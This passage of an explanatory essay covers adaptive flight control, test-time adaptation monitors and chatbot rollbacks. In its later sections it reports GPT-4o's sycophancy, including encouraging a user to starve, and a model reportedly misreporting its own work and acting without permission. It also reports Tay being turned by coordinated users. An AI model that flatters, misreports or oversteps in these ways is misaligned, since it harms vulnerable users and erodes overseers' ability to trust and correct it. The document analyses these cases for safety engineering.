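Adaptation brought no consistent improvement. It generally improved the pitch response, and in one test the network cut the unwanted rolling by about 30% and Pilot A said the aircraft felt more like the undamaged one. But in two of Pilot B's three tests, adaptation led to a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response keep reinforcing each other.

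Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced most of this to one weight in the pitch network. The weight reduced the pitching that occurred when the pilot moved the stick sideways, but it also distorted the roll response. Increasing a weight in the roll network could have corrected the distortion, but that weight hardly changed because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. A smaller dead zone might have fixed this, but it would also have made the networks more sensitive to ordinary errors.

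The aircraft behaved almost the same in this task at all three frozen positions, but the networks learned different weights in different tests, partly because of how the pilot flew. Approving a system like this therefore means approving many possible controllers, and a successful test flight shows how only one of them behaves.

The pilots adapted too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same failure. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by moving the stick diagonally without realising it. This left the network less to improve and may have changed what it learned. The comparison would be different for a pilot encountering the damage for the first time.

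### When the original controller is no longer good enough

The best argument for adaptation is that damage can make every earlier version of the controller unsuitable. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues note in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System* that crews who have landed severely damaged aircraft have usually been both very skilled and very lucky. Adaptive control could reduce the need for such skill and luck. Switching the adaptation off leaves the aircraft in danger, because the pilot then has to land it with a controller designed for an undamaged aircraft.

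A second F-15 test gives a better idea of when this would matter. The engineers made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the front, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how much margin the ordinary controller had left. At the mildest of the five settings he lists, the strength of the pitch control loop could have fallen by about 46% before the aircraft became unstable, compared with about 7% at the most severe.

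Adaptation increased the stability margins and brought the aircraft closer to the response the pilot wanted. But the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, and Bosworth concludes that the system needs to settle more reliably. NASA also had not yet flown with adaptation on at the most severe setting, where help would have been most valuable.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can use an adaptive controller without first proving that everything it might learn is safe. Run-time assurance puts limits on it while it operates. The best-known design is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

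- **An untrusted controller**, which may be adaptive or too complex to verify, normally runs the system.
- **A verified backup** performs less well, but engineers have shown that it keeps the system safe from a known set of states.
- **A monitor** tracks the state of the system.
- **A switching rule** determines when the backup takes over.

Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup can recover. The system must switch to the backup as soon as the untrusted controller could take the aircraft out of $R$ before the backup can act. If it waits until the aircraft has left $R$, the backup can no longer save it.

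Suppose an aircraft must not go below a certain height. It is descending at speed $v$, and the monitor and switch together take a time $\tau$ to act. During that time, the untrusted controller could make the descent faster, with an acceleration of up to $b$. The backup then slows the descent at a rate $a$. The height needed above the limit is

$$h = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}b\tau^2 + \frac{(v+b\tau)^2}{2a}.$$

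The first two terms are the height the aircraft loses before the backup takes over, and the last is the height it loses while levelling out. With invented values of $v=50$ m/s, $\tau=1$ s and $a=b=5$ m/s², these losses are 52.5 metres and 302.5 metres.

| Situation | Height at which to switch |
|---|---|
| As designed | 355 m |
| The switch takes 2 seconds | 470 m |
| Damage halves the backup's ability to slow the descent | about 658 m |

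If the aircraft is damaged as in the last row but the monitor still switches at 355 metres, the aircraft reaches the height limit while descending at 39 m/s. The monitor and the switch both work as designed, but their designers calculated $R$ for an undamaged aircraft.

Switching very early would be safer in this respect, but it would also interrupt many normal descents. The US Air Force faced this problem with a system, used on F-16 fighters since 2014, that takes control from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the system waits until almost the last moment when it can still pull up.

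Bomben and colleagues describe a simpler protection on the NASA F-15, a "floating limiter" that checked the neural network's commands. It allowed small, fast corrections and large, slow ones, but restricted commands that moved too far too quickly. If those commands persisted or crossed an outer limit, it disengaged the research system. The limiter protects against a sudden failure of the network's computer, but it is less suited to catching a network that has learned a poor response, because a small, smooth correction can still be badly timed.

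The X-15 also shows that a monitor can leave its validated conditions. The circuit that cut off the yaw damping followed its rule correctly, but nobody had designed that rule for a spinning aircraft. The MH-96 also had fixed-gain channels that NASA considered adequate for emergencies. They ran alongside the adaptive channels and covered certain electronic failures, but did not lower an excessive gain. A rule that switched to the fixed gains alone at the first sign of oscillation might have given Adams back some control, but it is unclear whether that would have been enough, since he was already in a steep, upside-down dive 17 seconds before the break-up.

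Run-time assurance is therefore most useful when the adaptive controller is the main danger and the aircraft is undamaged. After severe damage, the original controller may be a poor backup, and engineers may not know $R$ for the damaged aircraft. The monitor could then switch away from the only controller able to fly the aircraft.

### What aviation regulators accept

US and European aviation regulators are starting with models that do not change after approval. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA plans to proceed in steps and to treat the two differently.

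Similarly, the 2024 guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models trained in advance but not learning in operation. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, open for comment until February 2026. The draft machine learning standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, also focuses on models trained before use.

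The main reason is that engineers trace each safety requirement to a design and a test, and the test results may not hold for a changed version, as with Waymo's software updates. Learning in operation could also make two aircraft of the same type behave differently, so a pilot's experience in one might not carry over to the other. Accident investigators would have to work out what each aircraft had learned before they could explain what it did. In the F-15 tests, similar failures led to different weights, which suggests that these concerns are realistic.

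If a frozen model becomes outdated, its maker has to retrain it on the ground and have the new version approved. That may be acceptable for a model that recognises runways, because the crew can switch it off and land by other means, but retraining on the ground cannot help a crew whose aircraft has just lost part of its tail.

Run-time assurance is a possible route to approval for functions too complex to verify fully. ASTM International's standard for it, F3269, revised in 2021, describes how to use monitors and backups to keep a complex function within safe limits. An applicant still has to show that the backup is good enough, which is hardest for the kind of damage that adaptive control is meant to handle.

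Designers can also get some of the benefits of adaptation without learning in flight. Thompson and Welsh suggested in 1970 that if one gain was not enough, engineers could fix several in advance and have the aircraft switch between them according to flight conditions. A manufacturer could likewise prepare and test separate controllers for particular kinds of damage, such as a jammed stabilator. Like the FDA's predetermined change control plans, this approach covers only what the manufacturer foresaw. It also requires the system to identify the failure correctly in flight, which the F-15's neural network did not have to do.

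## Models that adjust themselves to new data: what experiments show

The neural networks on NASA's F-15 learned from a measured error, because sensors showed at once whether the aircraft had responded as the pilot wanted. An image classifier usually gets no such signal, since correct answers arrive late or never. In test-time adaptation, a deployed model updates itself using only the unlabelled inputs it receives, without anyone approving the new version.

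The main attraction of models that adjust themselves is speed. If a camera runs into fog, nobody can label foggy pictures, retrain the model and test it before the fog lifts. Most of the evidence comes from image benchmarks, where researchers know the correct answers but hide them from the model, so they can measure when its adjustments help and when they do harm.

### How Tent works

Many later methods build on the one that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Tent*. Tent adjusts a model so that it becomes more certain of its predictions. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy of the prediction is

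$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c .$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class is equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because confident predictions in their tests were more often correct, and because heavier damage to the images raised the entropy.

Tent changes only the network's normalisation layers, which rescale each internal feature $x$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

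For each batch of inputs, it works as follows:

1. It replaces the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ from training with those of the current batch.
2. The model makes its predictions for the batch.
3. Tent calculates how the entropy of those predictions depends on each scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and moves them a small step in the direction that lowers it.
4. The model uses the new scales and shifts on the next batch.

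The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. In fog, for example, low contrast might shrink many features, and the first step would restore them to their usual range.

Tent set a record in 2020 on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage such as noise, blur and fog. Its error was 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for re-estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ alone and 50.2% for a model trained to withstand noise. When a model trained on house numbers had to read handwritten digits, Tent cut its error from 18.2% to 10.0%. In the opposite direction, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. Tent makes a model more certain of its predictions, which helps little when most of them are wrong.

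### Why certainty is a risky target

Suppose a model has to sort 50 photographs of cats and 50 of dogs.

| Model | Average entropy | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Gives its chosen class 80% each time, and is right 80 times | 0.50 | 20 |
| Always certain and always right | 0 | 0 |
| Says "dog" with certainty every time | 0 | 50 |

The last two models have the same entropy, although one is perfect and the other ignores the photographs. If all 100 photographs showed cats, the last model would be wrong every time, but its entropy would still be zero.

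A little calculus shows how a model can slide towards this. Let $p$ be the probability of "dog" and $z=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ its log odds. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p).$$

Moving $z$ further from zero lowers the entropy, so minimizing entropy raises the probability of whichever class is already ahead, whether or not it is correct.

An adjustment that affects all the images at once also lets the majority change the predictions for the rest. For example, a model might give each of three dogs an 80% probability of "dog" and one cat 40%, classifying all four correctly. If an update multiplies the odds of "dog" by 1.5, the dogs rise to 86% and the cat to 50%. The total entropy falls from 2.17 to 1.92, so the update counts as an improvement. Once the cat passes 50%, raising the probability of "dog" further lowers the entropy of all four images, and the model starts the next batch already biased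 towards "dog".

Tent applies its shifts inside the network, so they affect the predictions less directly. Wang and colleagues knew that a single prediction can trivially reach zero entropy, so they optimised whole batches with shared parameters. The example shows that a collapse is still possible with shared parameters.

### Long streams and periodic resets

The ImageNet-C results could not reveal a slow collapse, because Tent restarted from the original weights for each kind and severity of damage. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a much longer test called Continually Changing Corruptions. Each run has 7.5 million images, and one kind of damage gradually fades out while another fades in. The researchers held the difficulty constant within each run, at a level where the unadapted model would get about 34%, 17% or 2% of the images right.

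RDumb is also the name of the paper's own method, which is deliberately simple. It restores the model's original weights every 1,000 batches and otherwise runs ETA, an existing version of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain or repetitive inputs. The table gives the mean accuracy of a standard image network over nine runs at each difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
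| No adaptation | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Re-estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA (restores 0.1% of the weights at each step) | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (ETA with a penalty for moving far from the original weights) | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb (ETA with full resets) | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

On the medium runs, resets raised accuracy from 1.1% to 38.9%. Re-estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ did not collapse, probably because it starts afresh with each batch and so cannot accumulate errors. EATA came close to RDumb here but was less dependable on other networks. With a vision transformer on the medium runs, EATA got 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb got 50.2%.

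Resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly. It reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage after about 200 batches, then declined more slowly than it had improved. The exact reset interval was not critical as long as it was not too short. On separate data, accuracy was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 batches and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but it fell to 42.1% with one every 125, which left the model little time to adapt.

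Periodic resets happen on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model is failing. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) instead proposes a reset when the model's predictions become more concentrated on a few classes than they have recently been. The method resets the layers nearest the output first, which preserves some of what the model has learned. On the hard runs, a newer adaptation method called ROID reached 12.5% accuracy by itself, 15.4% with periodic resets and 22.2% with the proposed method. In one hard test where each kind of damage lasted for an unpredictable time, periodic resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%. Lim and colleagues tuned their method on a small part of the hard data, which may have inflated its results there, but it also performed better than the alternatives on three other benchmarks.

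Other recent work supports the same conclusion. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that RDumb's accuracy drops sharply after every reset. Mishra's *RDumb++* (2026) resets in response to signs of drift, which gained two to three percentage points on the medium runs.

These results strongly support keeping the original weights and being able to restore them without first diagnosing the fault. Press and colleagues found that the weights grow abnormally large during a collapse, but only after accuracy has fallen, so an operator who waits for a clear symptom may act too late. With a method like Tent, a backup also takes little storage, because the operator needs to save only the parameters that change.

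But a reset, like any rollback, is little help if the original model is useless in the new conditions, as it was on the hard runs. Even at the 22.2% accuracy that Lim and colleagues reached, a model gets almost four in five images wrong, so for most purposes the sensible response would be to withdraw it. Resets also do not guarantee an improvement. With one type of transformer, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard runs, while the unadapted model scored 9.3%.

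### When the inputs do not show whether to adapt

*When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?* (Jhawar and Wang, 2026) proves that the unlabelled inputs may not contain enough information for an operator to tell whether adapting will help.

A blood test with invented figures illustrates one of their results. Healthy patients have readings that average 8, and sick patients have readings that average 12, both with a standard deviation of 1. Half the patients are sick, and the model calls a reading above 10 "sick". If the average reading then rises from 10 to 11, the model could adapt by moving its threshold up to 11. That is correct if a new analyser adds 1 to every reading, but wrong if the analyser is unchanged and the average rose because 75% of the patients are now sick.

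| Cause of the higher average | Errors if the threshold stays at 10 | Errors if it moves to 11 |
|---|---|---|
| The analyser reads 1 too high | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| More patients are sick | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the adapted model misses sick patients just when there are more of them. It is impossible to distinguish the two causes from the average alone, but possible from the full spread of readings. Jhawar and Wang also construct a case with two versions that differ only in the correct answers, so no amount of unlabelled data is enough to distinguish them, as with pure concept drift. Adapting the model lowers the error rate from 56% to 25% in one version and raises it from 21% to 53% in the other.

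Their theory also shows that small shifts are not worth correcting. An adapting model has to estimate the shift from a limited batch, and the estimate contains random error. For a simple two-class model that moves its threshold to the batch average, adaptation helps only if the shift is larger than about

$$\frac{\sqrt{m^2+s^2}}{\sqrt n},$$

where $m$ is half the distance between the two class averages, $s$ is the standard deviation within each class and $n$ is the number of inputs in the batch. With the blood test's figures, $m=2$ and $s=1$, so the shift has to exceed about 0.56 for a batch of 16 patients, or 0.28 for a batch of 64.

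The order in which inputs arrive can matter as much as their content. Jhawar and Wang tested five options, including leaving the model alone, on the same damaged images in random order and in an order that grouped similar images. The best option differed between the two orders in 157 of 270 comparisons. A selection rule that ignored order could not adjust its choice to match. A rule that tracked changes across the sequence of images did much better in these tests, but lost its advantage when the researchers varied the conditions at random.

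Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, tested adaptation on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Their method re-estimated the normalisation statistics from each batch and averaged the predictions for each image and its mirror image. It worked well when batches mixed different classes, but when images arrived one class at a time, accuracy was 22.6%, compared with 50.9% without adaptation. If a batch contains only dogs, subtracting its average removes some of the features that identify dogs. A method can therefore fail badly even if it keeps no memory between batches. A wildlife camera filming one herd for an hour would produce such single-class batches.

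The same researchers addressed this with a controller that requests a few correct labels, mainly for images where the adapted and unadapted models disagree, and then chooses between the two models for each batch. This brought accuracy back to 51.3%, which prevented the damage but was barely better than leaving the model alone. The controller also gained less where adaptation is reliably good. On ImageNet-C, always using the adapted model gained 1.4 percentage points, while choosing batch by batch gained only 0.6.

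### Monitoring a model as it adapts

Even without labels, a monitor can sometimes detect that adaptation has stopped working. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) monitor a model that keeps changing, using no labels from the new conditions. Their alarm, like that of the prediction-powered monitor of Zhang and colleagues, goes off when the average error since launch clearly exceeds the error at validation plus a tolerance.

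To estimate errors without labels, the monitor flags predictions with low confidence. It chooses the cutoff that best separates right from wrong answers on 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions. It repeats this after every update, because methods like Tent make the model more confident in general. Let $F$ be the share of new inputs that it flags, $A$ the share that it flags although the model is right, and $M$ the share that it does not flag although the model is wrong. The error rate is

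$$E = F - A + M .$$

The monitor can observe only $F$. If $A_0$ is the share of correct answers that it flagged in the original conditions, and if $A \le A_0 + M$, then

$$E \ge F - A_0 .$$

For example, if $A_0$ is 5% and the monitor now flags 40% of inputs, the error rate is at least 35%, before allowing for sampling error.

Under this assumption, the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, which was 20% in the experiments. The monitor is not guaranteed to detect a real failure, however. If the model becomes confidently wrong, $M$ rises while $F$ stays low. The assumption and the bound still hold, but the monitor raises no alarm.

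The monitor did well on several tests. When severe noise was present from the start, it raised an alarm within 25 batches of 32 images for every method in the main comparison. It also detected a collapse that the researchers caused by setting Tent's learning rate far too high. It raised no alarm on undamaged photographs, or on satellite images where the error rose but remained tolerable. But with methods that adapt only the network's last layer, it missed severe shifts until the researchers replaced confidence with a different signal. Operators also cannot check the assumption without labels from the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues note that monitors without labels need some assumption of this kind to control false alarms.

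An average since launch is slow to reveal a change, and the delay grows with the length of the good run before it. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate for $n$ batches, then collapses and gets everything wrong. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the average crosses the limit after $d$ more batches, where

$$\frac{0.2n+d}{n+d}=0.25 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d=\frac{n}{15}.$$

The detection delay grows from 67 batches after 1,000 good ones to 1,000 batches after 15,000. Starting a new average at each reset would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delay may be too long where late detection is much more harmful than a false alarm.

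A monitor can also fail because it relies on the same errors that the model uses to adapt. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of quantities such as electricity use and traffic, for which the correct values eventually arrive. Each forecast covers 96 time steps, and the model issues a new one at every step, so consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 target values and have closely related errors. The monitor's guarantee assumes that the order of the errors carries no information, and the overlap breaks that assumption. In a simulation where nothing had changed, a standard monitor raised a false alarm in 58 or 59 of 60 runs, compared with 2 or 3 when the forecasts did not share values. A false alarm can do harm if it triggers a response that disturbs a working model.

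Han and colleagues also found that successful adaptation can hide a lasting change. The adapting model corrected its errors within 96 steps, so they no longer revealed the change in conditions, while an unadapted copy's errors stayed high. The X-15's controller similarly compensated for its own faults so well that pilots rarely noticed them. An operator unaware of the change may later reset the model to a version that no longer suits the conditions.

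Keeping the original model running alongside the adapted one is therefore useful. This takes some extra computation but provides a backup and a comparison, which may show that adaptation isn't worthwhile. When feedback arrived as it would in real use, the unadapted forecasting model was more accurate in 29 of 30 comparisons.

### Declining uncertain cases

A model can also keep its weights fixed and decline cases where its confidence is low, which is called abstention or selective classification. Its coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) showed that this can work well under familiar conditions. On ImageNet, its method guaranteed with 99.9% probability that the correct class would be missing from the model's top five guesses in no more than 2%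 of the cases it answered, while the model still answered almost 60% of all cases.

In this invented example, a model examines 1,000 skin photographs from the clinics where its developers validated it, then 1,000 from a clinic that uses a different camera.

| Model's confidence | Photographs | Errors, familiar clinics | Errors, new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 | 150 |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 90 |
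| Low | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The operator can choose how many cases the model should answer:

| Cases the model answers | Coverage | Error rate, familiar clinics | Error rate, new clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7.6% | 28.0% |
| High and medium confidence | 90% | 4.0% | 26.7% |
| High confidence only | 60% | 1.0% | 25.0% |

Declining 40% of cases removes most of the errors at the familiar clinics but barely helps at the new clinic, because the model is often wrong there even when it is confident. Coverage stays at 60%, so an operator who watches only how often the model declines would see nothing unusual.

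Confidence can fail like this because it reflects how clearly a case falls on one side of a boundary, not how closely the case resembles the training data. Suppose a model was trained on skin lesions between 2 and 6 mm wide, and its log odds of "suspicious" equal the width in millimetres minus 4. It gives a 6 mm lesion an 88% chance of being suspicious. For a 20 mm mark, the log odds are 16 and the probability is above 99.9999%, although the training data included nothing that size and the mark could be a tattoo.

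Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, show that a common class of neural networks is almost always highly confident on inputs far from the training data. Images cannot be arbitrarily far away, since each pixel has a limited range. The researchers reduced the problem by training networks to be less confident on inputs far from the training data.

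Tests on realistic shifts still show the weakness. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that as covariate shift grew, declining uncertain cases became less effective at separating easy inputs from hard ones. The tests included a cancer-detection model applied to images from a different hospital system. Rescaling the confidence scores did not close the gap because it left the ranking of cases unchanged, just as recalibration could not repair the sepsis model's ranking of patients. Methods that changed the ranking, such as combining several networks, helped more.

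Unlike adaptation, abstention cannot make the model itself worse. But someone has to handle the cases the model declines, and a shift that lowers the model's confidence can send a person far more of them at once, as in the San Francisco blackout. When adaptation works, it can improve the answers to every case.

Combining adaptation with a rule for declining uncertain cases takes care, because Tent raises the model's confidence, so more answers pass a fixed confidence threshold, including wrong ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) describes a combination for language models that choose between set options. The model declines inputs with a high risk score and accepts an update only if the update improves accuracy in the new conditions without reducing it in earlier ones. Checking this requires labelled cases from the new conditions. Until they arrive, the model can only decline more cases, and its risk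 score may not identify the right ones.

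## Recalling a chatbot: GPT-4o's rollback and the options of AI developers

When a language model only has to choose between set options, its developer can collect labelled cases for each option and check every update against them. A general-purpose chatbot has no set options, so its developer can test only a sample of what people will ask. People use it to debug software and to decide whether to leave a marriage, and they find new uses without telling the developer.

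Suppose a company tests an update on 10,000 conversations drawn at random from current use. A kind of request that makes up one in 20,000 conversations has a 61% chance of not appearing in the test. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, that kind of request would come up 25,000 times a week.

A chatbot can also leave its tested conditions when nobody has changed the model. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that raises its hourly prompt limit because customers ask for it. Under the old limit, software that ran the model as an autonomous agent stalled a few minutes into each hour. With the higher limit the software works, and people begin to use it to run a political destabilisation campaign and steal trade secrets.

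### How GPT-4o became sycophantic

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Almost everything known about the causes comes from that account and a shorter one it published earlier the same week.

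OpenAI makes such updates by training an existing model further. The model first learns to imitate good responses. It then writes its own responses, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct and whether users like it. Training makes the model more likely to produce high-scoring responses.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

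A small example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Someone describes a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest reply or a flattering one. The main signal scores the honest reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If ratings have a weight $w$ in the total, training favours flattery when

$$0.5(1-w)+0.9w > 0.8(1-w)+0.4w \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w>0.375.$$

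Now suppose that each of three changes shifts 15% of the weight towards user approval. The honest reply still scores higher after any one or two of them, but all three together raise the weight on user approval to 45%, and the flattering reply then scores higher. The FDA asks device manufacturers to assess the combined effect of planned changes because of problems like this. OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

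### Why the tests did not stop the update

The fixed sets of test questions, which covered areas such as maths, coding and personality, gave generally good results. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reaction and later said this was "the wrong call".

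OpenAI's decision to release the update looks careless in hindsight, but the company was weighing a vague unease against several measured results. The A/B test was the weakest of those results. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn more of them, so the test could not distinguish a more helpful model from a more flattering one.

Averages also hide rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 involves someone seeking approval for a dangerous decision, the share of thumbs-down ratings would rise by at most a tenth of a percentage point even if all those users complained, and many of them probably wouldn't, because they would be pleased to get approval.

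OpenAI wrote that people had also started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. Flattery that does little harm when someone shares a poem is dangerous when they ask about medical treatment. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that a Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported a decision to stop taking a medicine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked for encouragement to go hungry and received it.

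### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, while users shared screenshots of the flattery online. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving acceptably.

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The change was quick and removed much of the harm, but the model was still the one trained on the new mix of rewards. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

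OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat behaviour such as deception, hallucination and an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. It was also adding tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase with volunteers in some cases. OpenAI had said little about the April update beforehand because it expected few people to notice, but it now promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

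In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over faults of this kind. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was less prone to laziness but was not always honest with users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* adds that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model misbehaved more often than its predecessors.

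This was a more cautious decision than the one in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it the day before its developer conference. But this time test results counted against the model, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI would stop a release because a few testers felt uneasy. Cancelling a release is also easier than a rollback, because no customer depends on the model yet.

### Is the earlier version safer?

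Restoring an earlier version has some value in an emergency. That version has already been in use, so its common faults have probably been found and customers may have learned to work around them. But the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also gone through a release process that did not test for sycophancy.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reports that it was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy and the focus of lawsuits over self-harm and delusions. OpenAI may have changed the model again after the rollback, so these facts may not exactly describe the version it restored. Still, they suggest that the rollback removed the sycophancy the update had added but left a good deal that was already there.

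Older models can also lack safeguards that their developer has since built. The design company ZURB reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the developer Anthropic, responded to all ten direct requests with explicit content that Anthropic's rules forbid. The sample is small, but if the requests were independent, the true rate for similar requests is very likely above 74%. The model still handled more than a million requests on one day in August.

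Sometimes the old and new versions are each better at something. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. According to Infobae, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures and scored lower on OpenAI's tests of health questions.

| Test | October 7 version | October 29 version |
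|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The drop on MentalHealthBench is about 2.2 standard errors if the two scores are equally uncertain, so it is probably not due to chance. OpenAI did not publish comparable figures for the reduction in flattery, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile. A rollback would restore both the accuracy and the flattery.

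The Luna update is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's promise to treat hallucination as a possible reason to block a release, although the new version still makes fewer errors than August's model, GPT-5.6 Luna. As with medical devices, how an update is judged depends on which version it is compared with.

### Tay: a chatbot that users changed

Microsoft's chatbot Tay failed in 2016 without a faulty update. Microsoft had designed it to imitate a good-natured young American woman on Twitter. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that within hours it began repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and withdrew Tay after 16 hours.

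Users helped to shape both chatbots' behaviour. ChatGPT's users gave ratings, and OpenAI used these in a training run and then reviewed the result. The review failed, but OpenAI had a fixed earlier version to return to. Tay's users altered its behaviour directly, with nobody checking the changes first. If Microsoft had restored Tay to its state on the first morning, the same people could have altered it again by the afternoon. The periodic resets that keep image classifiers from collapsing would help much less against an opponent who can repeat a successful trick.

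Withdrawing Tay also caused little disruption, because hardly anyone relied on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about Meta's Galactica, a model that invented facts and that the company withdrew after three days. They worry that companies will be slower to withdraw a model once other businesses have built products on it.

### The options short of shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that developers prepare a range of responses, most of them milder than withdrawal. The last column of this table combines their recommendations with the assumptions in their hypothetical scenarios.

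| Response | Examples | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit users | Block people who misuse the model, or keep access only for an approved list | A reliable way to identify users |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Exemptions for customers such as emergency services |
| Limit functions | Filter outputs, or stop customers from training the model further | Filters that recognise dangerous output |
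| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools | A policy on use, and checks on what customers do |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power, or delete it | Fallbacks for customers, and staff with authority to act at any hour |

O'Brien and colleagues treat rollback mainly as something to offer customers while the newer model is restricted or switched off, rather than as a category of its own. They also warn that an earlier model may share the fault, in which case the developer may have to remove several versions.

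Developers should decide in advance what would trigger each response. One proposal is to set a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering and a high one for a shutdown, since too many false alarms would make staff ignore them. In one scenario, the developer automatically cuts off most customers when users mark more than 3% of responses as unsatisfactory. That rule would catch a model that answers the wrong questions, but it would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the update was good at satisfying users.

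The other difficult choice is who may stop a model. O'Brien and colleagues mention the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the production line. If OpenAI's expert testers had had that power in April 2025, one of them might have stopped the GPT-4o update, but they might also have stopped several harmless updates that only sounded unfamiliar.

### Fable 5 and its weaker substitute

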